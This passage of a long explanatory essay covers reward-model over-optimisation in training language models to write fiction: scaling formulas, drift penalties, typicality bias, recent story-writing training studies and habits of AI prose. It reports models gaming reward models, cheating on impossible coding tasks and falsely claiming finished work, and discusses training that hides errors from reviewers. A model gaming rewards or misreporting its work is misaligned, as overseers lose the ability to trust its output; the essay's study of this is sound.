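If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2. Picking the best of *n* drafts gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so *d* reaches 2 at about 150 drafts. With 60,000 drafts, *d* is about 3.2 and the gain falls to 0.66.

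Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to texts unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so even when answers become longer than readers want. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so their scores stayed useful for longer during optimisation. Reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

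The team proposed the formula for picking drafts after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But the experiment measured only the gap between two reward models, not errors in human verdicts, such as the preference for copied summaries among OpenAI's labellers.

### What later work changed

These formulas date from 2022, and later research has mostly confirmed the rise and fall they describe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape is uncertain.

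Developers can also collect new human verdicts on the model's latest work and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts diminishing returns under simple assumptions. Covering the same distance *d* in *k* rounds instead of one adds b·d·ln k to the true score, so going from two rounds to four adds as much as going from one to two.

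Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(smaller of ln M and K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. If *K* is the smaller, the model hasn't moved far enough to use everything the judge knows. If ln M is the smaller, moving further can't help, because the judge has nothing more to teach. When data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%.

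Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula fitted well, and far better than one in which the gain grows with the square root of *M*. But for the smallest judge, ln *M* without the square root fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The theory treats optimisation as picking among normally distributed drafts using noisy comparisons, which is close to the example of the 100 drafts. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses, rather than training a model to write new ones.

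A more accurate judge can train a worse writer. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI judges of stories, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict and some of which answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once trained a writer that reached a higher peak. The peaks differed by 126 Elo points on average, which means the better writer would win about two-thirds of head-to-head comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better writer when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

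The judge with the Latin blind spot shows how this can happen, since a judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to its errors on the texts that training will find. But Raychev and colleagues didn't establish that this was the cause. They measured quality with another AI judge, which also answered at once and may have favoured writers trained by judges like itself. When a different AI judge compared the writers' best work, writers trained by the quick judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which could easily be chance. The accuracy figures still give developers a good reason to test a judge by training with it as well as by counting its correct verdicts.

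### The penalty for drifting

The usual protection is the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues subtracted from the score, β log(π / ρ). Averaged over the model's texts, it equals β times the KL divergence. When the score *r* minus this penalty is as high as possible, the trained model's probabilities follow

π ∝ ρ · e^(r/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If β is 0.1 and two texts start out equally likely, one that scores 0.1 points higher becomes *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as the other. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, where the judge's training examples are a better guide.

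The penalty limits how far the model moves, whether the model is improving or exploiting the judge. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the true score was no higher with the penalty than without it, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

A strong penalty can also prevent useful learning. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, from 0.1 down to 0.002, when training story-writing models, and the weakest gave the highest quality by their measure. A stronger penalty might do better with longer training or a less reliable judge. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests letting the allowed drift grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

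Heavy-tailed errors make the penalty fail in a different way. Suppose the starting model writes a certain absurd text once in a million tries, and the judge gives it 1,000 points by mistake. If the trained model writes that text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by 10 points, though its average text is no better. The penalty barely changes, because the KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than half of what comes from picking the better of two drafts. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, there are always exploits like this that raise the score a lot with little KL divergence. They searched for one in Starling 7B and found nothing close. Producing their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have raised the average score by 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of 13.

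### How a taste for the familiar narrows output

Besides the random errors and errors tied to a quirk described so far, judges show typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text to equally good but less usual text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces this bias to well-known findings in psychology. For example, people tend to like things more when they have seen them before, and to rate text more highly when it is easy to read.

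They measured a text's familiarity by ln ρ, the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives it. If the judges' scores contain a bonus for familiarity with weight *w*, then

r = quality + w·ln ρ

Putting this into the formula for the trained model gives

π ∝ ρ · e^(quality/β) · ρ^(w/β)

For texts of equal quality, the middle factor is the same and drops out, which leaves

π ∝ ρ^(1 + w/β)

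Training therefore raises the original probabilities to a power above 1. If *w* is twice β, the power is 3. Suppose the starting model opens a story with the kettle 60% of the time and with the stairs 40%, and the two openings are equally good. The cubes of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.216 and 0.064. Dividing each by their sum gives the trained model's probabilities, which are 77% for the kettle and 23% for the stairs.

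Rarer choices lose a larger fraction of their probability. If four equally good openings start at 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of stories, the last one falls from one story in 20 to about one in 1,200. A weaker drift penalty (a smaller β) strengthens the effect because it raises the probabilities to a higher power.

More data or a more accurate reward model would not help, because a model that perfectly reproduces the judges' preferences also reproduces their bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point, but also reports that narrowing isn't inevitable. It reports that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model's output either less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

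### Evidence for the bias

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses rated equally correct, people usually rated the more predictable response as more helpful. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its relative predictability went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

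In four other datasets, the more predictable response won in 54% to 62% of pairs. That evidence is weaker because the team couldn't hold correctness constant, and because GPT-4 picked the winners in one of the datasets.

Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more predictable one may be clearer or better organised, and preferring it for that reason isn't a bias. The responses in HelpSteer were answers to a chatbot's users, and readers of fiction may care less for the familiar. The measured weights, 0.57 and 0.65 depending on the pretrained model, can't be put directly into the formula to find the power, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. The study therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size in training.

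Fine-tuning on examples can also narrow the range of a model's output. In a test with Tülu 3, a family of models with a published copy from each stage of training, Zhang and colleagues scored poems for diversity based on how much their meanings differed. The score was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after fine-tuning on examples, and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation. The larger drop came from fine-tuning, before any preference training, though preference training then roughly halved the remaining diversity.

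*Is the Judge Its Twin?* also found a large early change. In Zephyr, one of the two model families tested, fine-tuning on examples made stories 24.9% less surprising per token, as measured by a model from another family. After preference training the figure was 24.0%, so that stage added nothing to the drop. This doesn't contradict the poem results, because the two studies measured different things. Stories can become more alike while the wording of each stays equally surprising.

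### Asking for five answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one. A narrowed model gives the most typical answer to each request, so it repeats the same joke whenever it is asked for one. Asking for a list produces more variety because a typical list contains several different jokes.

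For example, three ordinary requests for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a childhood friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

People rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar.

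| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities that verbalized sampling also asks for seem to matter more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on questions with many short answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as just asking for many answers, or worse. In one version of the test, with GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, coverage was 92.8% without probabilities and 87.2% with them. Short factual answers are a poor guide to fiction, but the result is a reason to try asking for a list without probabilities first.

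Verbalized sampling uses more computing for each request, and less capable models sometimes write worse with it. Someone also has to choose among the five stories, and an AI judge that favours familiar writing may well pick one with Elara in it.

Developers can instead change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare but good responses in the training data, give unusual responses more weight, or reward novelty and surprise along with usefulness. These methods still need a judge to tell good unusual responses from bad ones.

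### Repetition that no single text reveals

A reader who sees only one story about a character named Elara has no reason to object to the name. By the tenth such story the name grates, because the fault is repetition, which can't be seen in any single story.

A judge that scores one text at a time can't detect repetition across texts, even if its scores are accurate. Suppose it correctly gives the kettle opening 8.0 and the stairs opening 7.9. Without a drift penalty, a model gets the highest average score by using the kettle opening in every story, and the judge would still give the thousandth one 8.0.

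Comparing two stories doesn't solve the problem. If both open with a warm kettle, that opening can't make either one lose, and the more often the model uses it, the more often both stories will share it. Raychev and colleagues trained a model on the verdicts of a judge that answered immediately, and in one run, 94% of the stories at the run's peak began with the same line. The AI judge that measured quality still rated them highly.

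A developer could instruct the judge to give lower scores to stories with kettles. This would work for a known habit, but it would also lower the score of a story that needs a kettle, and training could lead to another device that the instructions don't cover.

The drift penalty does increase with repetition, because π rises as the model writes something more often. With β at 0.1, a model that once used an opening in one story out of 1,000 and now uses it in nearly all of them loses about 0.7 points. But the penalty measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, not how much repetition readers will tolerate, so it penalises a device that was already common at the start very little.

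To count repetition directly, the reward has to depend on several texts at once. For example, developers could subtract the chance that two random stories share an opening. If the kettle appears in a share *p* of the stories, the reward becomes

8.0p + 7.9(1 − p) − (p² + (1 − p)²)

This is highest when *p* is 52.5%, so the model would use the two openings almost equally often. The developers still have to decide how heavily to penalise repetition and when two openings count as the same. A magazine editor might not want a second story that opens with a kettle in the same year, while a reader who asks for only one story may not care how many other people got the same opening.

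### The dispute over "fuzzy" research tasks

These problems matter for AI safety because developers want AI systems to take over safety research. Much of that work requires judgement, such as deciding what an experiment implies, and safety researchers call these tasks "fuzzy". Writing the code for an experiment is mostly "crisp", meaning that people can check whether it succeeded.

After Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as intended, increasingly looked solvable. Simple changes to training had sharply reduced misbehaviour in tests, and Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code. But Leike reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite much work on them in 2025, and said that the need for research taste might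 slow the automation of research.

To get around this, Leike suggests training models on examples of good research taste. Developers could also let models try many ideas, most of them uninteresting, then filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments many times. In any case, decisions that depend on taste take up only a small part of researchers' time.

Trying many ideas and filtering them is another case of picking the best of 100 drafts. Suppose the apparent value of a result is the sum of its real value, luck, and a flaw in how the researchers measure value, each with a variance of 1. The best-looking of 100 results scores about 4.3, with 1.4 from each source. Repeating every experiment many times removes the luck. The real value of the best-looking result then rises from 1.4 to 1.8, but so does the contribution of the flaw. Replication can't remove the flaw, because every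 repetition contains it.

So Leike's proposal should work well where the measure of success is sound. The TasteVal results support this, since Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments more efficiently than experts when a program scored every result. The argument from time is weaker, because choosing what to measure may take an afternoon and still determine whether the next six months of work are useful. An unsigned comment under Leike's post adds that judgement isn't a separate stage of research. Even routine coding involves decisions about what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can check all the fuzzy parts separately.

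Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, are more worried. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that if developers train a model on reviewers' approval, its remaining errors will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. The model's research could look convincing and lead people to trust a dangerous system, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone.

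Suppose a model's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They miss 26 errors in all. If training then removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain, and the share that reviewers catch falls from 74% to 35%. Bowkis and colleagues are right that the errors become concentrated where reviewers miss them, but the number of missed errors also falls, from 26 to 17.

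The outcome is different if training makes errors harder to spot instead of removing them. If half of the 72 obvious errors that disappeared have become subtle ones, there are now 54 subtle errors, and reviewers miss about 49 errors in all. The argument therefore depends on how often a model learns to produce wrong answers that look right. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. These tests show that models sometimes pretend to succeed, but not how often they do so undetected, because the testers caught these cases.

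The argument about shared errors is stronger. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and the only risk is that this assumption is false, the chance is 20%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their training and may repeat the same mistake across far more papers.

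Bowkis and colleagues regard writing as an easier case, in which people can supply a reliable training signal. People can do this for a single dull opening, because the reader can see everything that matters. Their signal is less reliable when standards are disputed, or when a phrase becomes tiresome only after a hundred stories. Mistakes in fiction are also easy to discover and correct, because readers complain and developers can retrain the model. In safety research, people may discover a mistake only after a dangerous system is in use.

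Leike answers that people only need to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability, whose work they can still read and understand, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can understand research and still misjudge it, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they accepted the ether, a supposed medium for light waves.

One proposal is to study the problem with tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Developers could train a model on the non-experts' approval, then have the experts count the remaining errors. If the non-experts missed fewer errors than before, training would have removed more errors than it disguised, at least on those tasks.

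## What happened when models were trained to write better

The best evidence that a model has learned to write better comes from people who compare stories without knowing which model wrote them. Most studies use another AI judge instead, which may give high scores to the same tricks as the judge that gave the rewards in training.

In 2025, Jia and colleagues made an early attempt in *Writing-Zero* to apply the kind of training that works for mathematics to tasks without checkable answers. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL*, they trained a separate AI judge to compare pairs of texts, which required a dataset of human preferences and a second model to teach the judge.

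Three studies from autumn 2026 tried different ways of training models to write stories. Raychev and colleagues varied the judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, added penalties during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* changed the criteria as training went on.

| Study | What gave the reward | What judged the results | Human readers |
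|---|---|---|---|
| Raychev and colleagues | AI judges trained on a larger AI judge's verdicts | Mainly the larger AI judge | None |
| Baldo and colleagues | A reward model trained on Reddit votes, minus penalties | GLM 5.2, an AI model | None |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | A frozen copy of the untrained model | Three people and several AI models | 500 pairs of stories |

### Larger judges and larger writers

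Raychev and colleagues needed far more verdicts than people could supply, so they used one AI judge to train others:

1. They trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories, with Reddit votes deciding which story was better. This reference judge agreed with the votes on 79% of a separate set of pairs.
2. The reference judge picked the better story in about 21,800 more pairs. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices.
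3. A language model wrote two stories for each prompt. A small judge compared them in both orders, and the team discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.
4. Direct preference optimisation made the preferred story likelier, and the model then wrote new pairs.
5. The reference judge compared stories from different points in training, and the team converted its verdicts into Elo scores.

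The judges that were most accurate on a fixed set of stories were usually not the best trainers, but larger judges did help. Among judges that answered immediately, one with 4 billion parameters brought a writer of the same size to a peak rating of 1488. Using a judge with 14 billion parameters raised the peak to 1719, and keeping the smaller judge but doubling the size of the writer raised it to 1736. On the usual Elo scale, stories produced with either change would beat those from the original pair about 80% of the time.

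The results also depended on when training stopped. In a separate comparison, one writer learned from a reasoning judge that had been trained on the reference judge's verdicts. The writer's score peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. A writer that learned from an untrained version of the same judge scored 542 at that step. Training the judge led to better stories at the peak but slightly worse ones at the end.

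The reference judge gave all of these scores, and it may be much less reliable on a trained model's stories than on the human-written ones it learned from. The team also checked results with a second AI judge, but did not test the effect of size that way.

### Penalties for new tricks

Baldo and colleagues started from a model with 35 billion parameters and LitBench's reward model. Their method tries to catch the writer's tricks while training is under way:

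1. At each step, the model writes 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the stories. It knows which ones scored above average for their prompt, and it looks for faults that those stories share.
3. It can propose one new penalty, provided that it finds the fault in stories for at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it.
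4. A smaller AI model checks every new story against all the current penalties, and a program subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each one that applies.
5. The program drops a penalty once none of the sampled stories triggers it.

For example, a story that scores 12 but triggers three penalties gets a reward of 10.5, which is less than the reward for a story that scores 11 and triggers none.

The team also tested the model on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, an outside benchmark, to see whether it was exploiting the reward model. GLM 5.2 marked 96 stories on 22 criteria, and the team rescaled the marks to a total out of 100. They took a rising reward combined with a falling benchmark score as the sign of exploitation.

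| Training | Best benchmark score | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The last column gives the average score over steps 150 to 200, before penalties. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.26 points means the reward model predicts that readers would choose the unpenalised story about 78% of the time. But GLM 5.2 scored the penalised model's stories higher. The penalties slowed the decline without quite stopping it, since the penalised model also finished below its best score.

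Without penalties, the model wrote the same kind of story whatever the prompt, and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties target features that the reward model seems to have scored highly: heroes with ever more cosmic powers, circular dialogue that only sounds profound, sentimental epilogues, and sceptics who change their minds at once. Repetitive habits also appeared in the model's reasoning before each story, although the reward model never scored that reasoning. The share of it that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

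GLM 5.2 processes stories for many prompts together, so it can detect repetition across them. But every story with a twist that reveals a hidden hero then loses half a point, even if its plot needs the twist.

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and marked the benchmark, which weakens the evidence because training may only have removed what GLM 5.2 marks down. Baldo and colleagues tested for this in a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, where two other AI models also preferred the penalised version, by at least as wide a margin as GLM 5.2 did. They did not run this test on the stories.

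They also used the counselling data to test an alternative, repairing the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs showing the known exploits to its original 30,000 training pairs and started again. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. The repaired reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, almost the same as the original's 78.5%, so an accuracy test would have given little warning.

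### Adding one criterion at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* describes a method that needs neither human preferences nor a larger model. Its main experiment used 200 prompts and Qwen3-4B, a small model that could already follow instructions.

1. The model writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the untrained model compares every pair of stories on a single criterion, such as the coherence of the plot. Each story's score is the share of the other seven that it beats.
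3. Every 100 steps, the program adds a criterion, up to a total of 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

At step 250 there are three criteria: following the prompt, plot and character. Suppose that a story beats two of the other seven on the first, four on the second and five on the third. Its reward is

0.25 × 2/7 + 0.25 × 4/7 + 0.5 × 5/7 = 0.57

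The interval of 100 steps comes from a trial in which the researchers trained models on one criterion each. The models kept improving on their own criteria, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

The paper also works out how much a judge can contribute. If a model writes two drafts and keeps the one that the judge prefers, then

gain = average difference in quality × (chance of picking the better draft − 0.5)

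The judge's chance of picking the better draft is weighted by how much the drafts differ in quality. If drafts differ by 10 points on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gain over picking at random is 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2 points. The gain disappears if the judge can no longer tell the drafts apart, and it turns negative if the judge starts to prefer the worse one. It also disappears if the drafts become equally good, which is one reason to keep a model's output varied during training.

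The blind human test is the strongest evidence from any of the three studies. Three professionals with creative writing experience each read the same 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs (kappa 0.55). The trained model also won on each of the six narrower questions, where its lowest score was 61.5%, on coherence.

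AI judges mostly agreed with the readers that the stories had improved. GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories 73.9% of the time on one benchmark and 69.3% on another. Claude Opus 4.5 chose them less often, in 59.2% of comparisons, and when it scored stories one at a time, it gave the trained model a slightly lower score than the untrained one, 40.0 out of 100 versus 40.8.

To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers trained versions with and without each part. These are the versions' win rates against the untrained model on the first benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

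| | Whole rubric from the start | Criteria added one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Marks for each story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons between stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories. Introducing the criteria one by one added about four points on this benchmark, but on another the version given the whole rubric at once scored slightly higher. When the researchers shuffled the order of the criteria three times, the win rates were 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, so the order mattered more than the gradual introduction. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model cut the win rate to 50.5%, which fits Raychev and colleagues' finding that weak penalties worked best.

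The readers compared the trained model only with its earlier version, which was a weak writer. After training, GPT-5.2 still picked the stories of an untrained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters over the small model's 60% of the time, down from 88% before training. It picked those of an untrained 14-billion-parameter model 72% of the time, down from 98%. The study shows that a small model can improve considerably by judging itself, but not how a leading model would respond to the same training.

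### How deployed models write

The leading companies train their models on many tasks at once and publish few details, so outsiders have to study the prose itself. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted constructions that earlier research had linked to difficulty in reading. The main ones are:

| Construction | Example | Plainer version |
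|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | The kettle her father bought | The kettle that her father bought |
| Noun used as a verb | Calendar the funeral | Put the funeral in the calendar |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | The silence swallowed her question | Nobody answered her question |
| Stacked nouns | Hospital visitor parking permit rules | Rules about parking permits for hospital visitors |
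| Related words far apart | The kettle on the stove in the back kitchen was warm | The kettle was warm |

They also counted rare word pairs, meaning two neighbouring words that never appear together in a large sample of human text.

Nine leading or nearly leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, chatted with a simulated user, fixed software bugs and wrote school essays. The human text for comparison consisted of film and television subtitles, posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and high-scoring essays by American school students. Compared with the human text, all nine models more often gave inanimate subjects verbs meant for living things, and used more rare word sequences. Most also put related words further apart, strung more nouns together and, in conversation, left out "that" more often.

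These human texts are only rough matches. People in films don't talk like someone giving advice, and a model may use rarer word pairs than a 14-year-old because it has a larger vocabulary. The rare-pair comparison relies only on the essays, because the team had used the subtitles and Stack Exchange posts to decide which pairs were rare in the other two settings.

A second test avoids this problem. Clark and colleagues used a program to translate each of the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but roughly preserves the meaning. Most of the difficult constructions became less common, so the models could have said the same things more plainly. Translation tends to make any text plainer, but it changed the text of older, smaller models much less. In the Olmo 3 family, the effect was larger for the model trained to follow instructions than for the pretrained model,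 and larger still for the one trained to reason. This suggests that the difficult constructions come from later stages of training.

The evidence about readers comes from earlier experiments, in which people slowed down at unpredictable words and certain relative clauses. Nobody timed people reading these texts. A construction that slows readers in a laboratory may cause no trouble in context, and a novelist may want readers to pause at a phrase like "a silence that swallows a question".

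Older measures of difficulty give the opposite result. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) applied readability formulas to text from models such as GPT-4o and found it simpler than human text. On the Gunning Fog index, which roughly estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, human text scored 9.8 and a DeepSeek model's text scored 3.6. The results may differ partly because these models are older. But the formulas mostly rate text as easy when its sentences are short and its words are short or common, so "The rain ate the road" would count as very easy even though the reader has to work out the metaphor.

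### Writing for a right answer

Clark and colleagues think models write hard prose because of training on mathematics and code. People choose words that are easy both to say and to understand, and a pretrained model picks up this balance from their text. Later training on checkable tasks rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone can follow it. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at a time, which favours saying more in fewer words. On this account, the prose is hard because nobody judged it during training, not because models were trained too far towards a judge's taste.

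To test part of the explanation, the researchers trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each sentence had a shorter and a longer correct form, for instance with and without "that". When there was no penalty for length and the model was free to drift from its starting point, three runs ended up using the shorter form at different rates, ranging from 0% to 100%. With even a small penalty for length, every run used the shorter form almost every time. People use both forms and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

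The habit also spread to phrases that the model had not practised, such as "sure that" and "so that". It spread to only one of four less closely related constructions, and only when there was no penalty for drifting. The experiment shows that pressure to be brief can make a model's grammar less like a person's. It doesn't show that this happened to any deployed model, and pressure to be brief doesn't easily explain why a model would write that silence swallowed a question instead of the shorter "Nobody answered".

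The trend can reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult constructions than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, though the difference was clear in only eight.

### "Not this, but that"

Some habits of AI prose add words, so pressure to be brief can't explain them. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines sentences that reject one description in favour of a grander one, such as "We do not sell products. We build experiences." This example would be shorter without its first sentence. Classical rhetoric calls this kind of self-correction epanorthosis.

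The paper cites a large comparison of human and AI text, which found that models' style differed more from people's after training to follow instructions, and that the difference persisted in larger models. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of the same habit in Mandarin, suggests that research on biased judges may help explain where the habit comes from. If judges are impressed by such sentences when reading them one at a time, training will produce more of them.

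Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports that *Artificial Epanorthosis* found early signs that models overuse epanorthosis in some genres and underuse it in others, and tested several ways to reduce its use. Any remedy has to account for genre, because a general penalty would make the figure even rarer where models already use it too little.

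Counting alone can't identify the bad cases either. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which studies the figure in research papers on language technology, notes that a useful contrast and a pointless one may use the same words. "The kettle wasn't cold, it was warm" corrects a real belief if a character has just said that the house stood empty all week, but as the first line of a story it corrects something nobody has suggested. *Not X, but When* therefore judges each case by whether the context calls for it.

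The largest count comes from Graphite, a company that sells search marketing. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles on matched topics by nine recent models. GPT-6 Astra used "corrective framing" about 12 times as often as the human writers, although this category includes ordinary uses of "rather than" and "does not". Claude models used the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as people did.

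GPT-6 Astra also used 88% fewer em dashes than the human writers, and 29% fewer of the best-known signs of AI writing. OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid habits readers had complained about. If so, the training left less familiar habits in place, much as Baldo and colleagues' repaired reward model still had faults that the counselling model could exploit.

### Reward or imitation

A model that learns by imitating one author has no score to exploit, and it can pick up criteria that the author never stated. But it may copy the author's faults, and possibly whole sentences. Reward training needs no author to imitate and could in principle produce better work than any example, but it rewards writing that the judge overrates.

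A rough calculation suggests that imitation improved writing more than reinforcement learning did. Creative-writing students chose AI excerpts over human ones 27% of the time when the models were only prompted, and 58% of the time after the models were fine-tuned on a single author's works. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a fine-tuned excerpt would beat a prompted one about 79% of the time. By comparison, the model trained with reinforcement learning in *Rubric Curriculum RL* beat its untrained version 70.5% of the time.

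These figures come from very different tests. The students judged short imitations of famous authors, with the events already decided. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, readers judged whole stories written by a much smaller model, which had to invent its own plots.

A fair comparison would need several things that neither study had:

- **The same starting model.** It should also compete untrained, with a good prompt, to show what each kind of training adds.
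- **The same goal.** If readers are to judge resemblance to an author, the reward should include resemblance. If they are to judge quality, the imitator needs an author whose style suits the assignment.
- **Similar resources.** One method uses an author's complete works and the other uses many thousands of verdicts, so the researchers should report the cost of both and choose the best stage of training by the same rule.
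- **Direct blind comparisons.** The same readers should compare the two models' stories with each other and with human stories. Practised and general readers should vote separately, since they disagreed about prompted text.
- **Many stories per reader.** Ten stories by the same model would reveal a favourite opening that a single pair would hide.
- **A search for copied passages.** Otherwise the imitator could win with the author's own sentences.

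The test should also include a model trained by both methods, first on an author's works and then with rewards. Meta's rubrics, which were fitted to published writing, already partly combine the two by rewarding a model for qualities found in experts' prose. If imitation came first, a penalty for drifting from its starting point would keep the model close to the author's style instead of a chatbot's.

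## Whether judging quality requires self-awareness

The story-writing models improved without anyone giving them self-awareness or testing them for it. But the editor who preferred the stairs seemed to rely on being aware of their own reaction to the kettle. People use "self-awareness" to mean at least four different things, and whether a good judge needs it depends on which one they mean.

| Meaning | Example |
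|---|---|
| Felt experience | Feeling irritated by the kettle |
| Knowledge of one's own standards | Knowing that one tends to reject openings that set a puzzle |
| Reading one's own draft as a stranger would | Noticing that a sentence in one's own story will confuse anyone who doesn't know the plot |
| A lasting point of view | Caring about restraint for years, from one story to the next |

People don't seem to need felt experience every time they judge quality. A teacher marking an eightieth essay may feel only tired and still rank the essays sensibly. But the teacher may have needed to enjoy some essays years ago to learn what a good one is like. It is also unclear whether producing good work requires feeling. Creative-writing students slightly preferred excerpts written by fine-tuned models to those written by humans. If those models felt nothing, then writing short imitations of a known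 author doesn't require feeling, though inventing a new style still might.

An editor can judge well without knowing their own standards. Writers, too, can revise a sentence until it sounds right without being able to say what was wrong with it. When nine experts wrote down how they scored business proposals, adding those criteria made a model's predictions worse for seven of them. Knowing one's standards helps most when one of them is a bad habit. For example, an editor who knows they favour quick hooks when tired can reread the line they chose in the morning.

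Reading one's own draft as a stranger would matters mainly for producing work. A writer can easily forget that the reader doesn't know everything the writer knows, so many writers put a draft away for a month or give it to an editor. A language model can go further and read its draft in a new conversation, with no record of having written it. But it still has the same habits, so if it tends to call its heroines Elara, the name will seem as normal when it rereads the story as when it wrote it.

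Choosing between two openings takes a moment and doesn't require a lasting point of view. Writing a novel or running a research programme requires sticking to decisions for months, although a written plan can provide some of that continuity. A person's history may also shape their taste. Experiments described in PsyPost's *Scientists use AI to uncover the deep connection between self-relevance and art* linked an artwork's appeal to how much it relates to the viewer's sense of self. A judge with a different history, or none, might therefore have different but not worse taste.

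### Can a verdict pass on taste?

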